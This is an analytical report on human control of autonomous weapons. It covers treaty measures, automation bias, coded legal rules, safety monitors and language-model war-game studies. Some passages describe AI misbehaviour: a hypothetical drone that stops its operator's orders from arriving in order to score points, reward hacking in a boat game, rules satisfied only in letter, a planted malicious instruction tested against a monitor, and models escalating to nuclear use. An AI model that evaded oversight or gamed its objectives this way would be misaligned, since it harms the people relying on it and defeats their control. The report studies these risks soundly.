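The Geneva elements become more practical where they list measures for exercising control and judgement. These went through several drafts, and delegates described them as follows:

- A responsible chain of command. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that the July draft called for oversight by such a chain so that a human can assess whether the use of the weapon complies with legal requirements.
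- Limits on the types of target, on how long and where the weapon operates, and on the scale of the operation.
- A limit on the number of engagements, meaning how many attacks the weapon may make by itself. The chair's redraft in the final week left this out.
- No material change to the mission by the machine, unless a person makes or authorises it.
- The ability to deactivate the weapon, which Pakistan listed among the things that only human beings do.

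Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but it wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. It therefore joined Nigeria, Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and the Red Cross in asking to restore the explicit limit on that number.

The measure on changes to the mission lets a drone fly around a hill on its way to a road, but not move to another valley because the road is empty, or attack lorries because it has found no tanks. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair used "material" because he thought "substantially" was too ambiguous, though "material" hardly seems more exact.

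Türkiye understands this measure to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has already authorised. That reading could let a drone sent to find tanks attack a machine gun that fires on it from a roof, even though nobody chose that kind of target for it. Israel wanted a looser rule that would forbid only changes that violate the law of war. The drone would then have to follow that law without a person's judgement, and critics doubt that it can.

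Delegations also disagreed about whether the list is compulsory. The Red Cross considers every measure necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. Canada and Israel saw the list as a set of tools to choose from as circumstances require. Norway praised the chair's opening words because they made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped to produce consensus, but it leaves military lawyers with little to enforce.

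The Red Cross pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time, and that some require only that the user *can* impose a limit. Even if the measures were compulsory, a commander who is able to restrict a drone to one road but lets it search a whole province might comply.

### How area, time and number of attacks change the risk

A simple calculation shows why these limits matter so much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of drones meets 0.2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour and wrongly attacks 2% of them. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

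vehicles met per km² per hour × area × time × share wrongly attacked.

For a search of 10 square kilometres lasting half an hour, this gives 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02, or one wrongful attack in every fifty such missions. For the commander's search of 100 square kilometres over six hours, the result is 0.2 × 100 × 6 × 0.02 = 2.4 wrongful attacks. The classifier is the same, but the expected harm is 120 times greater because the area is ten times larger and the search lasts twelve times longer. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack rises from about 2% to about 91%.

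A smaller search also finds fewer real targets. Suppose the long mission makes on average 3.6 correct attacks and the 2.4 wrongful ones. If the military vehicles are spread evenly, the short mission makes only 0.03 correct attacks, and 40% of attacks are wrong in both missions. To improve that share, the commander has to center the smaller search on the enemy, such as on a column that her scouts have just seen. A limit on area is therefore most useful when it forces her to learn more before launch.

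A cap on engagements, by contrast, would not reduce the share of attacks that are wrongful. If the long mission had to stop after one attack, it would make about 0.4 wrongful attacks and 0.6 correct ones on average, and the commander would lose most of the military benefit.

A cap on attacks still works when the estimated error rate is wrong. Suppose snow has fallen since the tests and the drones now attack 40% of the civilian vehicles they meet. With enough drones and no cap, the long mission would wrongly attack 48 vehicles on average, but a cap of one would limit it to one, whatever had gone wrong with the software. A drone that explodes on impact already has a cap of one, but a swarm of fifty has a cap of fifty unless someone sets a lower one.

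Norway suggested letting weapons make a limited number of attacks before someone has to authorise more. If the first strike hit a bus, for example, the commander would then see this and could stop further attacks. This requires a working communications link with the weapons or their return to base. Without either, the weapons must stop when they reach the limit.

### Whether a person in the process prevents mistakes

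Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate work even if nobody is watching. Human approval adds protection only if the person notices errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes this less likely. Stop Killer Robots calls this bias a threat to meaningful human control.

The American Patriot air-defence system killed three friendly airmen in 2003 with people at its controls. A Patriot battery tracks flying objects by radar, classifies them, and fires either automatically or on its crew's command. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond, the crew fired, and both men on board died. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The crew's training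 had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still in transit, so they had a poor picture of the aircraft around them.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it launched. Unlike in the first case, where a person approved the mistake, the people present did not realise that readying the launchers would cause the battery to fire.

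In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended more operator involvement. It also compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone. The same problem arises on a road where lorries and buses outnumber tanks.

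These cases show that a crew can fail to stop an error, but not how often crews succeed, because a shot that an operator cancels rarely leads to an inquiry. People can also introduce errors. Before the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, its combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

The reporting on Israel's Lavender software describes a different problem, in which people had too many targets to check. *Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's report for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. They said that the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and that, early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They also said that the army adopted the software's lists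 after a check of several hundred names found them about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 people who were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking that a target was male would catch women listed by mistake, but not policemen, fighters' relatives or men who shared a fighter's name.

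The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets legal requirements. The two accounts differ mainly about what analysts did, and outsiders can't settle this without records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected. The testimony is credible because it is detailed and comes from several people, but it cannot establish how every unit worked.

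Experiments can measure the effect of a machine's advice more directly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They gave participants advice, said it came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and described that source as more or less competent. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to an AI system could make soldiers trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public without military training or responsibility for a real aircraft.

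Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) simulated a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images with symbols that marked people as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision more often than not, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. Unlike an operator with live video, they could not look again before deciding, because the images had disappeared. A commander who has only a target list is in much the same position as the participants.

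Faulty AI advice can also mislead experts. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The trial was small and tested diagnosis rather than targeting, but the participants were professionals working in their own field.

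In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI. An approval step is therefore most likely to help where the operator has information that the software lacks, for example that a school has moved into a building since the last satellite picture.

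A tighter limit on the search may reduce harm more than a fairly good reviewer would. In the long mission with 2.4 expected wrongful attacks, an operator with a working link who rejected half of them would lower the number to 1.2. Cutting the search from six hours to half an hour would lower it to 0.2 without any reviewer. An operator would have to reject about 92% of the wrongful attacks to match that. A military can use both methods, but it should not accept a large, long search merely because someone will approve the strikes.

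### Attacks too fast for approval

Singapore's air-defence example is a serious objection to a rule that a person must approve every shot. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and first appears 14 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice it, understand the display, rule out a friendly aircraft and decide whether to fire.

None of the three standards requires such approval. The crew can exercise judgement before the missile appears, by switching on automatic fire only when an attack is likely and the sky is clear of airliners, and switching it off when a helicopter comes in to land. This satisfies Norway's reading as long as conditions do not change faster than the crew can react. In a crowded sky they might. The Tornado's crew died because a battery treated their aircraft as a threat in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Safe corridors, working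 identification equipment and a link to headquarters would have protected them better than giving the battery's operators a few more seconds to decide.

The argument from speed is much weaker for attacks on ground targets, where delay usually does less harm. Even when a rocket launcher leaves five minutes after firing, an operator has time to look at a picture. A full legal assessment may take longer, but officers can do part of it beforehand by deciding which areas and kinds of target are acceptable. When drones in Ukraine finish an attack alone, the reason is usually a failed link to the operator rather than a need for speed.

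Large drone attacks are a harder case. If 100 drones approach a base at once and an operator needs ten seconds for each, the last decision comes 16.5 minutes after the first. The base may have to let its guns select targets without an operator's approval. It could restrict them to small flying objects inside a closed zone and cap the number of shots, which would protect the base without allowing the guns to fire at people or vehicles on the ground.

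## Writing legal rules into the weapon's software

A base that lets its guns fire without an operator's approval relies on software to keep them within the limits people have set. These limits are programmed as rules, which the software checks after finding a target and before firing.

### From a sentence of law to a check

One legal rule forbids armies from attacking cultural property such as churches, museums and historic monuments. To turn it into a software check, a programmer restates it as a true-or-false condition, uses sensors and maps to supply the facts, and connects the result to the trigger. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines could obey the law better than soldiers do, used such a rule in a prototype. The rule blocks a strike if the software has identified the target with enough confidence and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

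The treaties protect the church itself, whereas code that blocks any strike close to a church on its map also blocks a strike on a tank across the road that would leave the church untouched. The code does not protect a chapel that is missing from the map, and someone has to decide how many metres count as "close".

Many legal rules have exceptions, and some of those exceptions have exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a notation for social, legal and ethical rules that lists exceptions in order and gives priority to the last one that applies. A rule for a drone might read, "Attack a tank in the zone, unless its crew has surrendered, unless a crew member then opens fire." If the crew surrenders and one member then shoots, the drone attacks. If the two exceptions were swapped, it would not attack. A lawyer reading the rule in ordinary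 English could easily miss that the order matters.

### The ethical governor

The best-known design of this kind is the "ethical governor", part of a robot architecture that Arkin described in a 2009 book. He named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe bounds. When another part of the weapon's software proposes a strike, the governor either passes the proposal to the hardware or blocks it.

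For a proposed strike x, call the prohibitions F₁ to Fₙ and the obligations O₁ to Oₘ. Each is true if it applies to x. The governor permits the strike only if

¬F₁(x) ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ(x) ∧ (O₁(x) ∨ … ∨ Oₘ(x)).

In words, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when and how it may use force. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement, because the law of war does not oblige anyone to attack.

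The design is cautious because the weapon can attack only when a rule obligates it to, so a weapon with no rules loaded attacks nothing. Without that requirement, a weapon could attack anything that no rule forbids.

Arkin's design also requires that a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and that the software's confidence in the target's identity exceeds a threshold for the mission. The software checks civilian harm last, in a separate step, but logically this is one more prohibition.

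Suppose the rules of engagement require a drone to attack enemy tanks inside a zone. The drone finds one tank alone in a field and another beside a full bus.

| Statement | Tank alone | Tank beside a bus |
|---|---|---|
| O₁: the target is an enemy tank in the zone | True | True |
| F₁: the target is outside the zone | False | False |
| F₂: the target is close to a protected building | False | False |
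| F₃: every available way to destroy it would cause too much civilian harm | False | True |
| Result | Permitted | Blocked |

Most of the difficulty is in F₃. The governor searches the combinations of onboard weapon and release point that would destroy the target for the one with the least expected harm. A small missile from the far side might destroy the tank and spare the bus, in which case F₃ would be false. Otherwise the software uses a table that compares the target's military importance (1 to 5) with the expected civilian harm (none, low, medium or high). In the prototype, importance 1 justified no civilian harm, 2 justified low harm, 3 and 4 justified medium harm, and 5 justified high harm.

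If the software classes the loss of the bus as high harm, it blocks the strike on a tank of importance 4 but permits the same strike on a tank of importance 5. Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical, so any army that adopted the design would have to set the actual values in the table.

The team tested the governor in a simulator with a drone that proposed to attack every enemy it identified. When soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another run, a convoy stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though it might have killed the people in the taxi. These runs show that the logic works when the facts it is given are correct. They provide little evidence of how the governor would perform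 on a real battlefield, because the design assumes that a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians accurately.

People can also change the rules. The prototype kept the law of war in a separate store, and the full design requires permission from two people to alter it. But the design also lets operators override individual constraints, so the protection it provides depends partly on who can override them.

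### Boundaries, lists and time-outs

Simpler limits do not require the software to recognise civilians. To enforce a geographic boundary, the software compares the position of the weapon or its target with a line on a map. A no-strike list holds the coordinates of places such as hospitals and schools, and the software blocks any strike within a set distance of them. A time-out ends the weapon's authority to attack when a clock reaches a set time.

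These checks are easy to write and test, but each can still fail. A no-strike list does not protect a clinic that moved after the list was last updated, and a weapon that misjudges its own position can cross a boundary without detecting it.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose combining such limits in a mission plan that pairs paragraphs of the written order with matching rules in code. In their example, a search-and-rescue drone flies in mountains where it is likely to lose contact. With or without a link, a dedicated chip on board checks each manoeuvre and blocks any that the plan does not allow. The drone's authority ends at the plan's limits. If a commander changes her mind while contact is lost, she cannot reach the drone until the link returns, so the limits have to be tight enough for it to operate without new orders until then.

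They also suggest that some classes of attack should go ahead only if separate systems, each belonging to a designated officer, all give permission, so that one hacked component could not authorise force by itself. The proposal is still a design with no field results, and its creators leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

### What engineers can prove about a safety monitor

A boundary is harder to enforce when a neural network flies the drone, because nobody can check in advance how the network will respond to every situation. Engineers can add a monitor to the network using the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), this architecture combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

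Suppose a winged drone must not cross a border. It flies at up to 30 metres a second over the ground, needs a turning radius of 60 metres, and measures its position to within 20 metres. Up to half a second can pass between one check and the start of a turn that the next check triggers. The safe controller must take over when the measured distance to the border falls below

30 × 0.5 + 60 + 20 = 95 metres.

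At the last check before the takeover, the drone measured its distance from the border as at least 95 metres, so the true distance was at least 75 metres. It flew at most 15 metres before it began to turn, which left at least 60 metres, just enough for the turn. This calculation doesn't depend on the network's behaviour, so the result holds even if the network steers straight for the border.

But the proof no longer applies if its assumptions fail, for example if jamming shifts the position reading by 500 metres, a tailwind pushes the drone above 30 metres a second, or a control surface sticks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore has the monitor also check whether the assumptions still hold. This helps more with a stuck control surface, which the drone can detect, than with a false position signal that looks normal.

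*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) accepts that the safe controller may perform worse than the one it replaces. For a weapon, engineers also have to work out what "safe" means, because a drone that breaks off an attack still carries a warhead and must come down somewhere.

Nobody can give a similar proof that a drone will never hit a civilian bus. The distance to a line has an exact definition, but a monitor that had to recognise buses would probably need a learned classifier, the kind of component it was supposed to guard against. For this reason, designers of safety monitors usually forbid them to use the output of learned components, but the resulting simple monitors perform poorly. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a monitor can use output from learned components without losing its guarantee.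 The paper concerns vehicles such as self-driving cars, and the conditions would be harder to meet where an enemy is trying to fool the sensors.

A system whose output varies randomly cannot be guaranteed to follow a rule on every run. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore discusses contracts that an AI agent satisfies with at least a stated probability. Even a high probability may not be enough. An agent with a 99.9% chance of complying in each decision has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of breaking a rule at least once in 1,000 independent decisions.

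### Facts and judgements that code lacks

A rule can use only the facts the software has. If a barn hides the bus from the drone's camera, F₃ comes out false and the governor permits the strike. The log will show that no prohibition applied, so an investigator who reads only the log would conclude the attack was lawful.

Proportionality would be hard to code even with perfect sensors. A programmer might write the ban on excessive civilian harm as

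H ≤ k × A,

where H is the expected harm, A is the expected military advantage and k is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify. No treaty gives a value for k or a unit for A. Lawyers can often agree on extreme cases, such as twenty deaths for one empty truck, but a program needs an answer for every case in between.

One shortcut is to ignore a strike's military advantage and cap the expected civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines the targeting decisions of language models, takes such a threshold from US military practice, where it is called the non-combatant casualty value. Software can easily compare an estimate with a cap, but the cap leaves out relevant information. Suppose it is five expected deaths. A strike with a 20% chance of killing all twenty people on a bus has an expected toll of four, so it passes. Fifty such strikes would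 each pass too, although their combined expected toll is 200. The cap is also the same whether the target is a headquarters or a nearly empty truck.

Several weapons attacking at once can create the same problem. If five drones attack vehicles around one market and each attack is expected to cause three deaths, each is within the cap, but the expected total is fifteen. A shared count would fix this but requires a working link between the drones. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) makes the general point that assurance becomes substantially harder when independent controllers interact, because engineers have to reason about the interactions as well as each controller's decisions.

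Other legal categories depend on what people are doing and why. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and has the purpose, judged objectively, of helping one side at the expense of the other. A programmer can't rely on "carries a rifle" as the test, because a shepherd may carry one against wolves. A man with only a telephone may be directing artillery fire, but a camera can't record the purpose of his call.

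Surrender raises a similar difficulty. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the prototype governor's logic makes the weapon hold its fire and send friendly forces a message to take a prisoner. This rule is correct, but it runs only if another part of the software has already recognised the surrender.

### Goals met in letter only

A learned controller can also obey every written rule while defeating the rules' purpose. Suppose a rule forbids releasing a missile while a civilian vehicle is within 50 metres of the target. A drone that has learned to destroy tanks quickly might release when an approaching bus is 51 metres from the tank. If the missile takes five seconds to arrive and the bus travels at 10 metres a second, the bus will be beside the tank on impact. The programmer should have applied the rule to the moment of impact, but the software would then have to predict where the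 bus will be.

A famous story about this problem, in which a simulated drone kills its operator, is false. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. When its operator forbade some strikes, he said, it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower. Newspapers reported this as an experiment. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had described a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running such a simulation.

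The reasoning behind the story is still sound. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile launcher it destroys. It finds ten, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. Obeying her earns the drone 60 points, but stopping her orders from arriving, by any means, lets it earn 100. A penalty for hurting the operator discourages one of those means but leaves the others. A penalty for ignoring her orders doesn't help either, because the drone can't ignore an order it never receives.

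A better rule would permit a strike only after explicit approval, so the weapon would gain nothing from an operator's silence. Arkin's governor has a similar default, since it blocks any strike that no rule requires. But requiring approval for each strike rules out attacks when the weapon has no communications link, and the ability to make such attacks is the main reason armies want autonomy.

In 2016 OpenAI described a real example from a harmless setting, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program it had trained found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, scoring points without finishing the race. This shows that a score can be a poor substitute for what its designers want, though not that a weapon would turn on its operator.

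### Tests of coded law and orders

Recent tests have mostly used planning software and simulated robots rather than real weapons, but they give some idea of how well rules work when written into software.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for software that plans medical evacuations. The monitor checks sequences of actions because steps that are lawful individually can break a rule together. In the paper's example, the planner obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds a note about ammunition to the cargo list, and sends the aircraft over. Checking each step separately would find nothing wrong, but the flight misuses the medical emblem.

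The monitor checks where things are, the order of events and the contents of documents. In a test with nine designed violations, each kind of check alone missed seven. All three together missed none, provided that the monitor also blocked actions that were only suspected violations.

In a larger test, a simple planner that did not know the rules broke them in 77% of 400 simulated missions. With the monitor, it never broke them, but it delivered a casualty's record in 85% of missions, down from 100%. The drop came entirely from 60 missions that the planner gave up because it could not reach any facility that the rules allowed.

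A small language model did similarly well with the monitor, though in far fewer runs. After the researchers planted a malicious instruction, the model reached a forbidden result in 6 of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. With so few runs, the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%. The researchers also wrote the scenarios around their own rules, which they admit makes the results look better. They found that a monitor protects only if every action that can produce the forbidden effect passes through it.

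Language models can also do the checking, but this gives weaker assurance. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated military checkpoint with written rules of engagement. A language model planned the movements of drones and ground robots, and then, with different instructions, judged whether each plan complied with the rules. The researchers tested four small models on ten commands each. Three models succeeded on every command that tested policy, and one failed on all of them.

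The judge itself gave those scores. One command was to send everything to the east gate, although the rules required at least one robot or drone at every gate. Some models obeyed and left the other gates uncovered. This failed under a strict reading of the rules, but the judge could still accept it. A judge built on the same model as the planner is likely to miss the same errors, much as two checks by one image classifier are.

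Translating law into code can also go wrong before any weapon uses it. For *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to turn four English rules into code. Three of the translations ran but encoded the wrong rule. One rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have treated a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station as touching it. Wiles accepted all three translations and found the errors only when he prepared the paper.

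Newer models would probably do better, and four sentences from one session are too few to estimate an error rate. But this kind of error is dangerous because the program doesn't crash. To find it, a reviewer has to test cases where the right and wrong versions give different answers.

Wiles also wrote a contract for an imaginary guard robot. The robot had to stop people who came within 100 metres of a house at night and stay within 200 metres of the house, and it could use a taser. The coded rules gave the right answers in all five test scenarios, but they did not specify whether "stop" means warn, block or tackle.

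### The case for partial rules

Arkin does not claim that his design settles every legal question. Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) quotes his technical report, in which he called the design "subject to major revision". He told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases." On this view, a weapon can refuse to bomb a marked hospital even if it cannot judge a hard case of proportionality.

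Such a check could prevent attacks like the one in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, when the crew of a US gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the US no-strike list, but according to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off without the list. They sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before they fired, but nobody there noticed that these matched the hospital's. A computer can compare two sets of coordinates in far less than a minute without understanding why hospitals matter.

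This is a persuasive argument for putting such checks on weapons, but it does not favour autonomous weapons in particular. The gunship had a human crew, and the same check could have blocked its guns or at least sounded an alarm. A partial rule makes a weapon safer only if people use the weapon as they would have without the rule. If a commander sends drones into a town she would have avoided without a no-strike list, the drones may spare every listed hospital and still kill more civilians.

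## Training language models to respect human values in military use

A program can check a building's coordinates against a no-strike list because the comparison has a definite answer. Militaries also want software for work without definite answers, such as summarising a hundred intelligence reports or drafting plans to take a bridge. They are turning to language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue it and can therefore write a summary, a plan or a list of proposed targets. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions COA-GPT, a US Army planning tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to draft possible courses of action.

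An officer can reject such a decision-support system's proposals, but people in a hurry often don't, so the values that shape its advice still matter. Developers instil those values mostly through training, because nobody could write a rule for every sentence a model might produce.

### How developers train values into a model

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The model can then continue a manual on the law of war or a speech calling for a massacre, since the collection probably contains examples of both.

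Developers then show the model examples of the answers they want. Suppose an officer asks how to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a bakery. A human writer might recommend confirming that the truck carries ammunition, using a small warhead and waiting until the bakery has closed. If the officer asks how to bomb the people queuing for bread, the writer supplies a refusal. Training on many such examples makes the model more likely to give similar answers.

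Writers can't cover every request, so the next stage relies on comparisons. The model produces two answers, A and B, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the careful plan scores 3 and a plan to strike at noon scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the careful plan is 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

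AI feedback can replace some of the human ratings. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write a list of principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then uses them to compare pairs of answers. Lawyers could read and debate such a list more easily than a hundred thousand ratings. The principles influence the comparisons, which in turn influence the model's weights. But the model does not execute the list as a program, so its behaviour can differ from what the list requires.

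For the same reason, training does not guarantee that a model will respect human values. Arkin's governor blocks a strike whenever one of its prohibitions applies, whereas training only makes some answers more likely in situations that resemble the training examples, and few raters have compared two plans for an artillery battle. Raters also judge text without seeing its consequences, so they may give a high score to a plan whose stated aim is to "minimise civilian harm" even if carrying it out would kill everyone in the market.

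### Restraint in simulated wars

Researchers use war games to test whether these tendencies persist in a crisis. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran eight imaginary countries that could negotiate, arm or attack. All five models tested escalated to some extent, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

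That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers instructed them to simulate a discussion among the players or simply state a team's decisions, which makes it hard to say how aggressive a model is in general.

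Both experiments used models that are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, then chose an action without seeing the other side's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, and the 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

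At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. The mildest action the models chose was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior is the clearest evidence about trained restraint. In games without a deadline, it escalated to tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it escalated to tactical nuclear use every time and won 75%. Payne suspects that RLHF had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records.

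Even then, GPT-5.2 showed some restraint. It described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets and avoiding population centres, whereas Gemini threatened to launch at cities. GPT-5.2 also never chose all-out nuclear war, though two of its games ended in one because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents. A tendency to spare civilians is worth having, but it did not stop the model from starting a nuclear exchange that then escalated out of control.

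The rules of the game explain part of the result. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that conceded was likely to lose. Some players also read in their briefings that their opportunity might not come again. Human players might have used nuclear weapons often under the same rules, but Payne had no human players for comparison. The scenarios differed in more than their deadlines, so something other than the deadline may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

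A simulation can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and, if well designed, which change in conditions triggers it. But it can't show how often this would happen in a real headquarters, where officers could question the advice and the model would work with messy reports over weeks. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are most useful as a warning to testers, because an army that tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious.

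### Recognising unlawful orders

A more direct test is to ask a model for something illegal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models prompts that explicitly violated IHL, such as requests for advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused, though the clarity of their explanations varied. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most models refused over 90% of the 322 prompts and the best refused more than 98%. It calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, with no guarantee that they will persist in longer exchanges or when a model has more freedom to act.

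The prompts also made the task easy because they stated the crime. An officer planning an unlawful attack is more likely to ask for the fastest way to clear a district by nightfall, and may not realise that the attack would be illegal. The model then has to notice that the district contains a hospital and work out how that affects the attack's legality. Refusals of openly illegal requests reveal little about how a model handles the grey zones between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful conduct, so *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* examines sequences of actions in a changing conflict.

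Li and colleagues tested whether models apply the law when nobody points it out. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and added legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. Nine models recommended a course of action for each scenario. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models used these to judge the answers by majority vote.

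| Model | Legally compliant decisions | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best figure is low for a planner, because a model that handles each legal issue correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten issues right in only about 43% of plans that raise ten. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. The large commercial models mostly made mistakes on difficult questions of proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

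Across the nine models in Li and colleagues' study, refusal and compliance rates have a correlation of about 0.69, mainly because the small models seldom refuse and seldom comply. These figures do not support the study's conclusion that refusals are "completely decoupled" from compliance. The link does disappear among the three leading models, since GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied less. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a good model understands the law. Models that named the relevant legal constraint more often also tended to comply more, which suggests that most violations came from overlooking the law.

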